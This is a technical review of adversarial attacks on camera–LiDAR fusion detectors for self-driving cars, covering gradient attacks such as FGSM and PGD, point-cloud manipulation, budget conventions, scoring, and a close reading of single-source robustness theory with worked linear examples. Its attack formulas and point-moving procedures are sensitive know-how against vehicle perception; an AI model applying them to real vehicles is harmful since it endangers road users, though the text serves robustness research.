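# Attacking One Sensor of a Camera–LiDAR Fusion Detector: Definitions, Experiments and Training Fixes

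## How fusion detectors work and how an attack on one input is measured

A camera–LiDAR fusion detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and a laser scan of the same street scene. It returns a box for each car, pedestrian or cyclist it finds, with a position, a size and a confidence. Developers of self-driving vehicles combine the two sensors because each measures something the other doesn't. A camera records colour and texture in fine detail but does not measure distance directly. A LiDAR measures distance to within centimetres by timing how long laser pulses take to bounce back, but it returns only sparse points, with little information about what they belong to.

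Engineers also hope that the combination will be safer. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) stated the assumption that, as long as an attacker cannot corrupt every sensor at once, some fusion algorithm exists that can fall back on the clean one. Even if such an algorithm exists, a network trained on ordinary, clean driving data may not be one. A single-source attack tests whether it is. The experimenter computes a small, deliberately chosen change (a perturbation) for one input, leaves the other input as the sensor recorded it, and measures how much detection accuracy falls.

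### What the network receives

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a driving dataset whose cameras have a resolution of 1600 × 900, so one frame holds 4.3 million numbers. The dataset's LiDAR makes 20 sweeps a second and records up to 1.4 million points a second, so each sweep has at most about 70,000 points. Each point has three coordinates in metres, accurate to about 2 cm, and usually a brightness value for the reflected pulse.

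A point cloud has no grid and no fixed number of points, so the designer has to choose an encoding. Some detectors take the raw points. Others project each point into the camera image and store its distance at that pixel, producing a depth map that lines up with the image pixel by pixel. A third group divides a top-down view of the scene into cells and stores a few summary numbers for each, such as the count of points, their greatest height and their mean brightness. *Multi-View 3D Object Detection Network for Autonomous Driving* (2016), which introduced the detector MV3D, used such a bird's-eye-view grid with cells 0.1 m wide because objects in this view keep their physical size at any distance and do not hide one another. Cells can also be small 3D boxes (voxels) or full-height columns (pillars).

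### One car through the network

With early fusion, the depth map joins the image as extra channels. If a red car stands 20 metres ahead, a pixel on the car holds both its colour and the 20 m reading, and the network's first layer adds these values using learned weights. With late fusion, one branch extracts features from the image and another from the LiDAR data. The network then concatenates the two sets of features, and a shared final part predicts the box. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, built one detector of each kind from the image detector YOLOv4.

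Papers don't agree on what "late fusion" means, so anyone comparing studies has to check which definition applies. As Wang and colleagues use the term, late fusion joins features. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reserve it for systems that match the finished boxes of two independent detectors, and Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, would call most feature-joining networks "mid-level".

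Many 3D detectors work in two stages, and it matters which stage first uses the second sensor. The first stage makes proposals, rough boxes where an object might be, and the second stage examines only those boxes. MV3D makes its proposals from the LiDAR bird's-eye-view grid alone. If an attack on the LiDAR input suppresses the proposal for a car, the second stage has no box to examine there, and the detector misses the car even if the camera image shows it clearly.

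AVOD, the detector introduced by Ku, Mozifian and colleagues (2017) in *Joint 3D Proposal Generation and Object Detection from View Aggregation*, also uses the image in the proposal stage. Several of the attack studies target it. *On the Role of Sensor Fusion for Object Detection* (2021) describes its steps. The network computes one feature map from the image and one from the bird's-eye-view grid, and places many candidate 3D boxes, called anchors. For each anchor, it cuts the matching patch from each map, shrinks both patches to 3 × 3, fuses them and scores the result. An anchor close to a car scores well and becomes a proposal. The second stage then cuts 7 × 7 patches for the best proposals, averages the image and LiDAR patches element by element, and predicts the class and the final box.

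Because of this averaging, an attack on one sensor can change the fused features even when the other sensor is clean. Suppose a feature that indicates "car" has the value 1.0 in both patches, so the mean is 1.0. If an attack on the image lowers the image patch's value to −0.6, the mean falls to 0.2, although the LiDAR patch is intact. A plain mean always weights both inputs equally, so only the learned layers around it can discount the corrupted one, and training on clean data gives those layers no examples of a sensor under attack.

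### Computing a perturbation

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights. This is a strong assumption, used mainly so that the attacker can compute gradients, which show whether slightly raising each input number would raise or lower the network's loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. A digital attack changes the input numbers directly, whether or not anyone could produce the same change with paint or lasers.

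The simplest such method takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the input, y the correct answer, θ the weights, L the loss and ε the budget, which is the most that any single number in x may change. The attack moves every number by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. They explain that tiny changes suffice because their effects add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m, a perturbation that follows the signs of the weights shifts the sum by εmn. Since n can run into the millions, the shift can be large even when the budget per pixel is small.

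Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π (projection) returns any number that has strayed outside the budget to its nearest allowed value. For images the attacker also clips to the valid range of 0 to 255. Take three pixel values, a budget of 4, a step of 3 and some invented gradients:

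| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 120 | 64 | 254 |
| Allowed range | 116–124 | 60–68 | 250–255 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.8 | −0.02 | +0.3 |
| After one step | 123 | 61 | 257 |
| After projection | 123 | 61 | 255 |
| New gradient | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| After a second step | 126 | 58 | 252 |
| After projection | 124 | 60 | 252 |

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so pixel B moves as far as pixel A. The gradient at pixel C changes sign after the other pixels have moved, and PGD then moves C in the opposite direction. FGSM with the same budget would have left C at 255 because it computes the gradient only once.

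Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD, which became the standard test. But their networks classified small images, so the result does not automatically apply to point clouds.

For a detector with several inputs, Wang and colleagues generalise the attack with a mask. Restricted to one source i, their formula reads

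$$\max_{\delta_i}\; L\big(f(x_1, \dots, x_i + m_i \odot \delta_i, \dots, x_n; \theta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_i, \quad \delta_j = 0 \;\text{ for } j \ne i$$

The perturbation δᵢ may change each input value by at most εᵢ, and every other source is left unchanged. The mask mᵢ is one where the attacker may act and zero elsewhere. It can cover the whole input or only the regions inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what someone could do by tampering with a vehicle. For LiDAR, Wang and colleagues shift the points themselves in space, which changes the depth map. The MAXSSN loss applies the same one-source-at-a-time restriction during training by taking the larger of the losses from corrupting each source in turn.

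The clean inputs still appear inside f, so the gradient for the image depends on the point cloud from the same frame. A white-box attacker on the camera therefore searches for image changes that outweigh the clean LiDAR reading. This is a harder test of fusion than pasting in a perturbation computed for a camera-only network. It is also harder than the black-box tests of Zhou and colleagues, which also disturb one sensor at a time in camera–radar systems, but use blur and lens distortion without computing gradients.

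The accuracy that the attacker removes is the leverage of that source:

$$\text{leverage}_i(\varepsilon_i) = \text{score on clean data} - \text{score with source } i \text{ attacked within } \varepsilon_i$$

### Why gradients work less well on point clouds

An image attacker can only change pixel values, while a point-cloud attacker can move, remove or add points. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, adapt a procedure for each of these three attacks to 3D detection. To move points, they run PGD on the coordinates and pull back any point that exceeds the distance budget. To remove points, they rank them by the size of their loss gradients, delete the highest-ranked few, recompute the ranking and repeat, removing up to 2% of the cloud over ten rounds. To add points, they place new ones on top of the highest-ranked existing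 ones, then move them to where they harm detection most.

Gradient-based attacks such as PGD need a usable gradient, and grid encodings partly destroy it. Suppose a point lies 1 cm from the edge of a cell 10 cm wide. Moving the point half a centimetre toward the edge doesn't change the cell's count, but moving it 2 cm lowers that count by one and raises the neighbouring cell's count by one. The derivative of the count with respect to the point's position is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the edge, so it doesn't indicate that the edge is close. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in Baidu's Apollo driving platform, where point counts and maximum heights gave zero gradients.

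Their remedy was a smooth approximation in which a point belongs partly to each of the eight nearest cells. Plain interpolation does this crudely. In an example from Cao and colleagues (2021), it gives a point lying wholly inside one cell a membership of only 0.504 in that cell. A steeper curve based on the tanh function raises the value to 1.0 and still provides a gradient to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a more general method, which runs the non-differentiable step exactly on the forward pass and substitutes a simple smooth function for it when computing gradients on the backward pass.

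Other detectors average the points in each voxel. The average is differentiable, but it gives every point in the voxel the same gradient, so the attack moves them all in the same direction. Some points then cross into neighbouring voxels, so the network receives a different grid from the one used to compute the perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues measured how misleading this can be by attacking SECOND, a voxel-based LiDAR detector, on the KITTI driving dataset. They used 40 steps of PGD and reported the share of its clean accuracy that the detector kept. With a budget of 7 cm it kept 103.19%, so the attack slightly improved it. With 10 cm it kept 93.77%. When they reversed the sign of every step, which should have helped the detector, it kept only 85.74% at 7 cm and 70.80% at 10 cm.

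A figure above 100% is a warning sign, because it means the attack did worse than leaving every point alone, which the budget always allows. Reversing the sign is not a principled fix. With voxels 0.2 m wide instead of 0.05 m, points crossed boundaries less often, and the ordinary attack at 10 cm was again the stronger one (89.55% kept, against 101.78% with the sign reversed). The voxel-crossing explanation fits this pattern well, but it also implies that someone who read only the 93.77% figure would not have learned how fragile the detector was.

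Newer work uses attacks designed for LiDAR. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, argue that FGSM and PGD don't account for the sparsity of the data or the gridding step, and that the encoder often filters out the point-by-point noise they produce. They instead used attacks that target the overlap between predicted and true boxes. On nuScenes, the damage to the voxel-based detector CenterPoint depended heavily on the kind of manipulation. The detector lost 65.5% of its average precision on cars when the attacker moved points, 15.1% when the attacker removed them and 3.9% when the attacker added them.

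Any measured leverage is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because the attack may not find the worst case. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) describes white-box attacks as giving an upper bound on the risk, which is right only if the optimisation finds the worst case. PGD probably comes close on images, but it can miss by a wide margin on gridded point clouds. If a study runs PGD on both inputs and finds the LiDAR side sturdier, the reason may be that its LiDAR attack was weak. A depth map solves only part of this problem. As a point moves, the distance written into its pixel varies smoothly, but the point still jumps from one pixel to another.

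### Budgets in different units

Wang and colleagues measure the image budget, ε, in pixel levels and the LiDAR budget, γ, in metres, and warn that the two are not directly comparable. They set ε = 2 and γ = 0.3 in their adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), but we can't tell from these values which attack is larger.

Whether a change of 2 pixel levels is larger than a 0.3 m change in LiDAR coordinates depends on how the two are measured. Relative to each sensor's precision, the LiDAR change is much larger. Two levels are twice the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, while 0.3 m is fifteen times the 2 cm accuracy that Caesar and colleagues list for the nuScenes LiDAR. Relative to each sensor's full range, the camera change is larger, at 0.8% of 255 levels compared with 0.4% of that LiDAR's 70 m. One could also count the numbers the attacker controls, which are about 4.3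 million in one nuScenes image and some 210,000 coordinates in a full LiDAR sweep. The changes could also be compared by how visible they are to a person, but people do not look at point clouds the way they look at photographs.

Even two LiDAR budgets in metres may limit different quantities. Wang and colleagues cap the change in each coordinate, while Zhang and colleagues cap the straight-line distance a point moves. A 10 cm budget lets a point move up to about 17 cm under the first rule and 10 cm under the second.

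"Equal" attacks on camera and LiDAR are thus a convention, and the choice of convention partly determines which sensor looks weaker. The same holds for other pairs of sensors. Zhou and colleagues found that camera perturbations did far more harm than radar ones. Their explanation, that the networks rely on dense image features and filter the sparse radar returns, is plausible, but the ranking still depends on the strengths they chose. They set blur, for example, by the size of the blurring window, which has no radar counterpart. Comparisons are more reliable when they involve attacks on only one sensor, such as two detectors under the same image attack or one detector before and after a change in training. When comparing sensors, a curve over many attack budgets is more informative than a single pair of numbers.

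### Scores and datasets

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the user chooses a cut-off below which boxes are discarded. With a lower cut-off, the detector finds more of the real objects (higher recall) but also reports more false boxes (lower precision). Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes.

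Benchmarks differ in what they count as a detection. Many require a minimum overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Caesar and colleagues instead match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, because a slightly misplaced box for a pedestrian may not overlap the true one. They average precision over the parts of the precision-recall curve where both values are above 10%, then average the results over distance cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Because they discard the rest of the curve, a strong enough attack can reduce a class's average precision to exactly zero.

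The nuScenes detection score (NDS) mixes mAP with five error measures for the objects found: position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing. In the notation of *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026),

$$\text{NDS} = \tfrac{1}{10}\Big[\,5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{\text{mTP}} \big(1 - \min(1, \text{mTP})\big)\Big]$$

where each mTP is one of the average errors. Suppose a detector has an mAP of 0.60 and the five bracketed terms add up to 3.55. Its NDS is 0.655. If an attack halves the mAP and leaves the errors on the remaining objects alone, NDS falls to 0.505, a loss of 23%. The same attack therefore looks less than half as bad in one score as in the other.

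Attack success rate is the share of objects on which an attack succeeds, but studies define success differently. Chandorkar and colleagues criticize earlier studies for counting objects the detector had already missed on clean data as successes. If a detector misses 20 of 100 cars before the attack and 30 more during it, counting all the misses gives a rate of 50%, while counting only the new misses among the 80 cars it first detected gives 37.5%. They also count a correct detection as a success for the attacker if its confidence drops below 0.15.

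Most of the experiments use one of three public datasets:

- KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, has 7,481 labelled training frames from a 64-beam LiDAR and forward-facing cameras, with labels only for objects in the camera's view.
- The Waymo Open Dataset has 798 training and 202 validation sequences of about 200 frames each, recorded with five LiDARs and several cameras.
- nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, one 32-beam LiDAR and five radars.

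## The definition of single-source robustness and what a linear model shows

Leverage measures how much damage an attacker can do to a finished detector through one sensor. To train a more robust detector, a developer also needs a quantity that training can reduce. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) proposed one. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, credited it as the first to formalise single-source robustness (NeurIPS, 2019). The paper's argument begins with a linear model that can be solved by hand.

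### Two sources that share information

Suppose that a quantity y depends on three pieces of information, z₁, z₂ and z₃, through fixed weights:

$$y = \beta_1^T z_1 + \beta_2^T z_2 + \beta_3^T z_3$$

Source 1 carries z₁ and z₃, and source 2 carries z₂ and z₃. For a camera and a LiDAR, Kim and Ghosh suggest thinking of z₁ as colour, z₂ as depth and z₃ as whatever both sensors reveal about the presence of an object. A linear fusion model stacks the two inputs and gives each part a weight:

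$$f(x_1, x_2) = \underbrace{w_1^T z_1 + g_1^T z_3}_{\text{read from source 1}} + \underbrace{w_2^T z_2 + g_2^T z_3}_{\text{read from source 2}}$$

This model predicts y perfectly on clean data if w₁ = β₁, w₂ = β₂ and g₁ + g₂ = β₃. The last condition fixes only the sum of g₁ and g₂. Because both sources contain z₃, the model can use it from source 1, from source 2 or partly from each without changing its clean predictions.

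Robust and fragile splits therefore fit clean data equally well, and ordinary training does not correct a fragile one. Both g₁ and g₂ multiply the same z₃, so each step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount and preserves any initial difference between them. If the shared weight is 4, training that starts from (g₁, g₂) = (0, 0) ends at (2, 2), and training that starts from (−1, 1) ends at (1, 3).

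To motivate their work, Kim and Ghosh describe a lopsided model that takes z₃ almost entirely from source 2, so noise in that source ruins the prediction. Such a model is possible, but they note in a footnote that the standard least-squares solution splits the shared weight evenly. The lopsided case is more of a worry in networks with several layers. If the branches join late, the network can rely on one input for a long time during training before it starts to use the other.

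### Noise in one source at a time

The quantity that Kim and Ghosh propose is the MAXSSN loss (for maximum single-source noise), the largest of the losses from corrupting one source at a time:

$$L_{\text{MAXSSN}}(f, \epsilon) = \max_i \; L\big(y, f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \epsilon_i, \dots, x_n)\big)$$

The definition uses the maximum because a detector that tolerates camera noise but collapses under LiDAR noise will reliably fail in some conditions, and so is untrustworthy as a whole.

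In the linear model, let every number in the corrupted source receive independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Source 1's copy of z₃ and source 2's copy receive separate noise, because dirt on a camera lens does not disturb a laser. If the noise in source 1 is ε₁ on z₁ and ε₃ on z₃, the prediction is off by β₁ᵀε₁ + g₁ᵀε₃. Squaring this and averaging removes the cross terms, which leaves

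$$\text{loss}_1 = \sigma^2\big(\|\beta_1\|^2 + \|g_1\|^2\big), \qquad \text{loss}_2 = \sigma^2\big(\|\beta_2\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2\big)$$

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The private weights β₁ and β₂ put a floor under each loss, and the designer can only choose where the shared weight goes.

For any given length of g₁, the remainder g₂ = β₃ − g₁ is shortest when g₁ points in the same direction as β₃. The problem is then to choose one number, the fraction of β₃ that source 1 carries. Raising the fraction increases loss₁ and reduces loss₂, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, provided that this happens at a fraction between 0 and 1. Writing r for (‖β₂‖² − ‖β₁‖²)/‖β₃‖², the solution is:

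| Condition | Best g₁ | Best g₂ | MAXSSN loss divided by σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖β₁‖² + ‖β₃‖² ≤ ‖β₂‖² | β₃ | 0 | ‖β₂‖² |
| ‖β₂‖² + ‖β₃‖² ≤ ‖β₁‖² | 0 | β₃ | ‖β₁‖² |
| Neither holds | ½(1 + r)β₃ | ½(1 − r)β₃ | ½(‖β₁‖² + ‖β₂‖²) + ¼(1 + r²)‖β₃‖² |

(In the main text of the paper, the formulas for g₁ and g₂ in the last row lack the factor β₃. The proof in the appendix has it.)

When source 2's private weight is very large, noise in source 2 does more harm than noise in source 1 even if source 1 carries all of the shared weight. The designer should therefore put all of the shared weight on source 1, and the loss is then ‖β₂‖². In the intermediate case, the designer gives more of the shared weight to the source with the smaller private weight, so that the two losses are equal.

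With β₁ = 1, β₂ = 3, β₃ = 4 and noise of variance 1, r = (9 − 1)/16 = ½, and the best split is (3, 1). The table compares this split with two others. All three predict perfectly on clean data.

| Split (g₁, g₂) | Noise in source 1 | Noise in source 2 | Larger of the two | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 + 9 = 10 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 10 | 20 |
| (2, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 13 | 18 |
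| (0, 4) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 9 + 16 = 25 | 25 | 26 |

### Noise in all sources at once

A simpler way to train for robustness is to treat the two sources as one long input and add noise to all of it. Because the noise in the two sources is independent, the loss in the last column is the sum of the two single-source losses. Training on this loss minimises ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖², whose minimum under the constraint is g₁ = g₂ = β₃/2, regardless of the private weights.

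The even split has the lowest average loss in the table, 9 per source compared with 10 for the split (3, 1), but its worst loss is 13 instead of 10. Which split is better depends on how harmful the worst case is. For a car that has to keep working whichever sensor fails, there is a strong argument for minimizing the maximum loss.

Kim and Ghosh prove that when neither source dominates, the gap in worst loss is at least a quarter of the difference between ‖β₁‖² and ‖β₂‖². In the example, the bound is 2 and the true gap is 3. When one source dominates, the gap is at least a quarter of ‖β₃‖². They also write that the simpler method cannot achieve low single-source error, which is a stronger claim than their formulas support. If the private weights are equally large, the gap is zero and both methods choose the even split.

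The calculation assumes equally strong noise in both sources. Kim and Ghosh acknowledge that equal levels are hard to define for pixels and 3D points, but answer that the aim of balancing the damage doesn't depend on the level. That is true, but the resulting model does depend on it. If the noise in source 1 has twice the standard deviation, its loss becomes 4(1 + g₁²), and the balanced split moves from (3, 1) to about (1.63, 2.37), which gives source 2 most of the shared weight. The convention for comparing pixel levels with metres therefore partly determines which sensor a MAXSSN-trained model relies on.

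### From noise to attacks

In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh replace the random noise with a perturbation chosen to do the most harm. They call the result ADVMAXSSN:

$$L_{\text{ADVMAXSSN}}(f, \eta) = \max_i \; \max_{\eta_i \in S_i} \; L\big(y, f(x_i + \eta_i, x_{-i})\big)$$

Here Sᵢ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows for source i, and x₋ᵢ is the other sources, which stay clean. The inner maximum is the attack on one source, and the outer maximum selects the source where the attack works best.

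They solve this for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Let y be +1 for "car" and −1 for "no car", and let the model answer with the sign of f. The product t = y·f is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ). With a budget of ε, the one-step attack FGSM lowers t by ε|w| for each weight w, so the total drops are

$$\text{drop}_1 = \varepsilon\big(\|\beta_1\|_1 + \|g_1\|_1\big), \qquad \text{drop}_2 = \varepsilon\big(\|\beta_2\|_1 + \|g_2\|_1\big)$$

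where ‖·‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of absolute values. The loss always rises as t falls, so minimising ADVMAXSSN means minimising the larger drop.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already derived this penalty for a classifier with one input. They noted that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more, because the gradient of a linear function points the same way everywhere. Their logistic regression model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when the attacker could change each pixel by a quarter of its range.

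The attack penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, while the noise loss sums their squares, so the difference between their effects grows with the number of inputs. With n weights of size m, noise with standard deviation σ typically shifts the score by σm√n, while an attack with a budget of σ per input shifts it by σmn. A nuScenes image contains 4.3 million numbers, so the attack shifts the score about 2,000 times as much as the noise does.

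The difference between noise and an attack can also reverse which source should carry more of the shared weight. Suppose source 1 has 100 private weights of 0.1 each, like a camera with many weakly informative pixels, while source 2 has one private weight of 3, and the two sources split a single shared weight of 4. The squares of the private weights sum to 1 and 9, so the MAXSSN solution under noise is still (3, 1). The absolute values of the private weights sum to 10 and 3. Under an attack with ε = 1, the split (3, 1) gives drops of 13 and 4, and the best split is (0, 4), with drops of 10 and 7. A model tuned to withstand noise in one sensor may therefore have put most of its shared weight on the sensor that is easier to attack.

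### A tie that joint adversarial training leaves open

Joint adversarial training attacks all sources at the same time, each within its own budget. Kim and Ghosh find that it should defend against single-source attacks as well as ADVMAXSSN does if the private parts of the two sources are reasonably balanced, meaning that their L1 norms differ by no more than the L1 norm of the shared part. They call this result surprising. In such cases, a developer could keep using joint training, which is the standard method.

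The numbers from the noise example meet this condition, since 3 − 1 = 2 is less than 4. With ε = 1, the drops are:

| Split (g₁, g₂) | Attack on source 1 | Attack on source 2 | Larger of the two | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (2, 2) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 | 8 |
| (0, 4) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 | 8 |

The joint attack causes a drop of 8 for every split in which g₁ and g₂ both lie between 0 and 4, because moving a unit of shared weight from one source to the other adds 1 to one source's drop and subtracts 1 from the other's. Joint training rules out splits with opposite signs, such as (−1, 5), where the drop is 10. But it does not favor (3, 1), whose worst single-source drop is 4, over (0, 4), whose worst is 7. The claimed equivalence holds only if something else selects the split with the smallest worst single-source drop.

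For example, if the model correctly classifies a car with t = 6, an attack on either source under the split (3, 1) lowers t to 2, and the model still classifies the car correctly. Under (0, 4), an attack on source 2 lowers t to −1, and the model misses the car.

The mistake is in the last steps of the proof in the appendix. Kim and Ghosh show that in the balanced case the two drops must be equal at the optimum, and they use this to compute the optimal value, ½(1 + 3 + 4) = 4. When they then list the optimal splits, they omit this requirement and let source 1 carry any fraction α of the shared weight between 0 and 1. But the drops are equal only when 1 + 4α = 3 + 4(1 − α), which gives α = ¾. With many shared features, one equation constrains many fractions, so there are many balanced splits, but joint training still allows all the unbalanced ones.

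Their condition also lacks an absolute value. As printed, it counts weights of β₁ = 9, β₂ = 1 and β₃ = 4 as balanced because 1 − 9 is less than 4, even though source 1's private weight exceeds the other two combined.

How bad this is in practice depends on which of the tied solutions training reaches. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate both before and after the attack. They proved that adversarial training by gradient descent converges to the weight direction with the widest Euclidean margin around the worst-case perturbed examples.

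Their theorem suggests that the fusion model would reach the even split. The two copies of z₃ are interchangeable under a joint attack with equal budgets, so if (3, 1) were a solution, (1, 3) would be too, but the solution is unique. The worst drop would then be 5, which is worse than the 4 that ADVMAXSSN achieves but much better than 7. This makes the objection to Kim and Ghosh's claim weaker, but the objection still holds. For attacks with a cap on each input number, the theorem's error bound also shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so an uneven initial split could persist through a long training run.

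A small difference between the budgets breaks the tie, and can make joint training select a split with a larger worst single-source drop. If the budget is 1.1 for source 1 and 1 for source 2, the joint drop is 1.1(1 + g₁) + (3 + 4 − g₁) = 8.1 + 0.1g₁, which is smallest at g₁ = 0. Joint training then selects (0, 4), with a worst single-source drop of 7, although a split of about (2.81, 1.19) would limit both drops to 4.19. Nobody can say whether 2 pixel levels and 0.3 m are equal budgets to within 10%, so this case is at least as realistic as the exact tie.

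### One number, or one for each sensor

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models Against Single-Source Adversaries*, point out that Kim and Ghosh formulated the adversarial problem but ran no experiments on it. Their own definition drops the outer maximum and gives each source its own figure. The single-source adversarial performance of a model f with respect to source i is its expected loss under the worst perturbation of that source:

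$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x_i + \delta, x_{-i}), y\big)$$

The subscript p indicates the measure of the perturbation's size, for instance its largest entry. Subtracting the expected loss on clean data gives the model's sensitivity to source i. Yang and colleagues argue that a model with redundant inputs should ideally have low sensitivity to each of them.

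For a car with a clean t of 6, the clean loss is 0.002. The sensitivities to the two sources are 0.124 and 0.124 for the split (3, 1), 0.046 and 0.311 for (2, 2), and 0.004 and 1.311 for (0, 4). These per-source figures show which sensor needs protection. Their maximum ranks the splits in the same order as ADVMAXSSN, but the maximum alone is not enough to recover the separate figures.

The maximum does not distinguish between models with the same worst loss. A detector with losses of 10 and 10 has the same MAXSSN loss as one with losses of 10 and 1, though the second is clearly better. In the camera–radar tests of Zhou and colleagues, a single worst-case number for each task would have reflected only the damage from camera perturbations. It would have left out the finding that the effect of radar perturbations depended on the task and was especially small in object detection.

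In their experiments, Kim and Ghosh supplement the maximum with a measure of balance. They report minAP, the lowest average precision when one source is corrupted at a time, and maxDiffAP, the largest difference between those scores. maxDiffAP can mislead on its own, because a detector that scores 40 with either sensor corrupted has a perfect maxDiffAP of 0, while one that scores 60 and 80 has a maxDiffAP of 20 despite being better in both cases.

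Sensitivity can be similarly misleading, because a model with low accuracy on clean data has little accuracy left to lose under attack. A detector that ignores the camera has zero sensitivity to camera attacks, and one that gives the same output for every scene has zero sensitivity to attacks on any sensor. The linear example avoids this problem by requiring perfect predictions on clean data. A trained network isn't guaranteed to meet that requirement, so its sensitivities are hard to interpret without its clean score.

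Sensitivity also differs from leverage in that it measures loss rather than detection accuracy. Under the split (3, 1), the attack multiplies the loss by about fifty, but the classifier still gives the right answer, so its accuracy would not fall.

Averaging the loss over scenes can understate the damage done by an attacker who can choose which sensor to attack in each scene. Suppose a detector relies on the camera by day and on the LiDAR at night. By day, a camera attack produces a loss of 10 and a LiDAR attack produces 0, and at night the figures are reversed. If half of the scenes are at night, the expected loss is 5 for each source, so the detector looks moderately robust and perfectly balanced. But an attacker who can switch sensors between scenes causes a loss of 10 every time. Kim and Ghosh's linear analysis takes the maximum over sources after averaging, which would give 5 here, while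 taking the maximum before averaging would give 10. The average is the right measure for an attacker who has access to only one sensor.

### What a deep network can do that a linear model cannot

In a linear model, an attack on source 1 lowers the score by the same amount whatever source 2 contains. The clean sensor can add evidence, but it can't make the model discount the corrupted one. The joint drop in the example stays at 8 for the same reason, and the designer can only move vulnerability from one sensor to the other.

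Nonlinear fusion can reduce the total. Suppose each sensor's branch produces a score for "car" and the network clips each score to between −1 and 1 before adding them. An attack on one sensor can then change the sum by at most 2, regardless of its budget or how many inputs it controls. With three sensors that all detect the car, two clean scores of 1 outweigh an attacked score of −1. With two sensors, the sum is 0, which shows that the sensors disagree but not which one was attacked. Yang and colleagues train a network to identify which of three inputs disagrees with the other two, which relies on the same majority.

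Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model cannot be flat around each training example and still give different examples different outputs. A network with a hidden layer can, though training may not find such a network. Their experiments also indicate that the linear model's penalty carries over poorly to deep networks. On handwritten digits, adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 worked well for a deep network. An L1 penalty on the first layer's weights was too strong even with a coefficient a hundredth that size, 0.0025, and the network had more than 5% error on its own training data. The penalty overestimates the damage a perturbation can do because no single perturbation can line up with the weights of every hidden unit at once.

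It is possible to apply the linear formula to a deep network one input at a time, using the gradient in place of the weights. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, approximate the rise in loss from an attack on source m as

$$\Delta L_m \approx \lambda \cdot \|\nabla_{x_m} L\| \cdot \|x_m\|$$

where xₘ holds the features that the network has extracted from the source and λ is the attack's strength relative to their size. Defining the budget as a fraction of each source's own features sidesteps the problem of comparing pixels with metres. It does not describe what an attacker could do to the sensors themselves, however.

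They attacked one source at a time in a network for video, audio and text, and found that attacks of equal relative strength did different amounts of damage depending on the source. They argue that joint adversarial training ignores these differences when it treats all sources alike. To address this, they add the gradient norms of all sources to the training loss. They left feature size out of this penalty because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking its features to zero. Robustness improved by 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on three datasets, none of which involved driving.

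The linear model does not explain these gains. The penalty is a sum over sources, and in the example with weights 1, 3 and 4 the gradient norms are proportional to √(1 + g₁²) and √(9 + g₂²). Their sum is smallest at the split (1, 3), where an attack with a unit budget on each input causes single-source drops of 2 and 6, which are less balanced than at the even split. Either the deep networks changed in ways that a linear model cannot, or the benefit came from smaller gradients overall rather than better balance between the sources.

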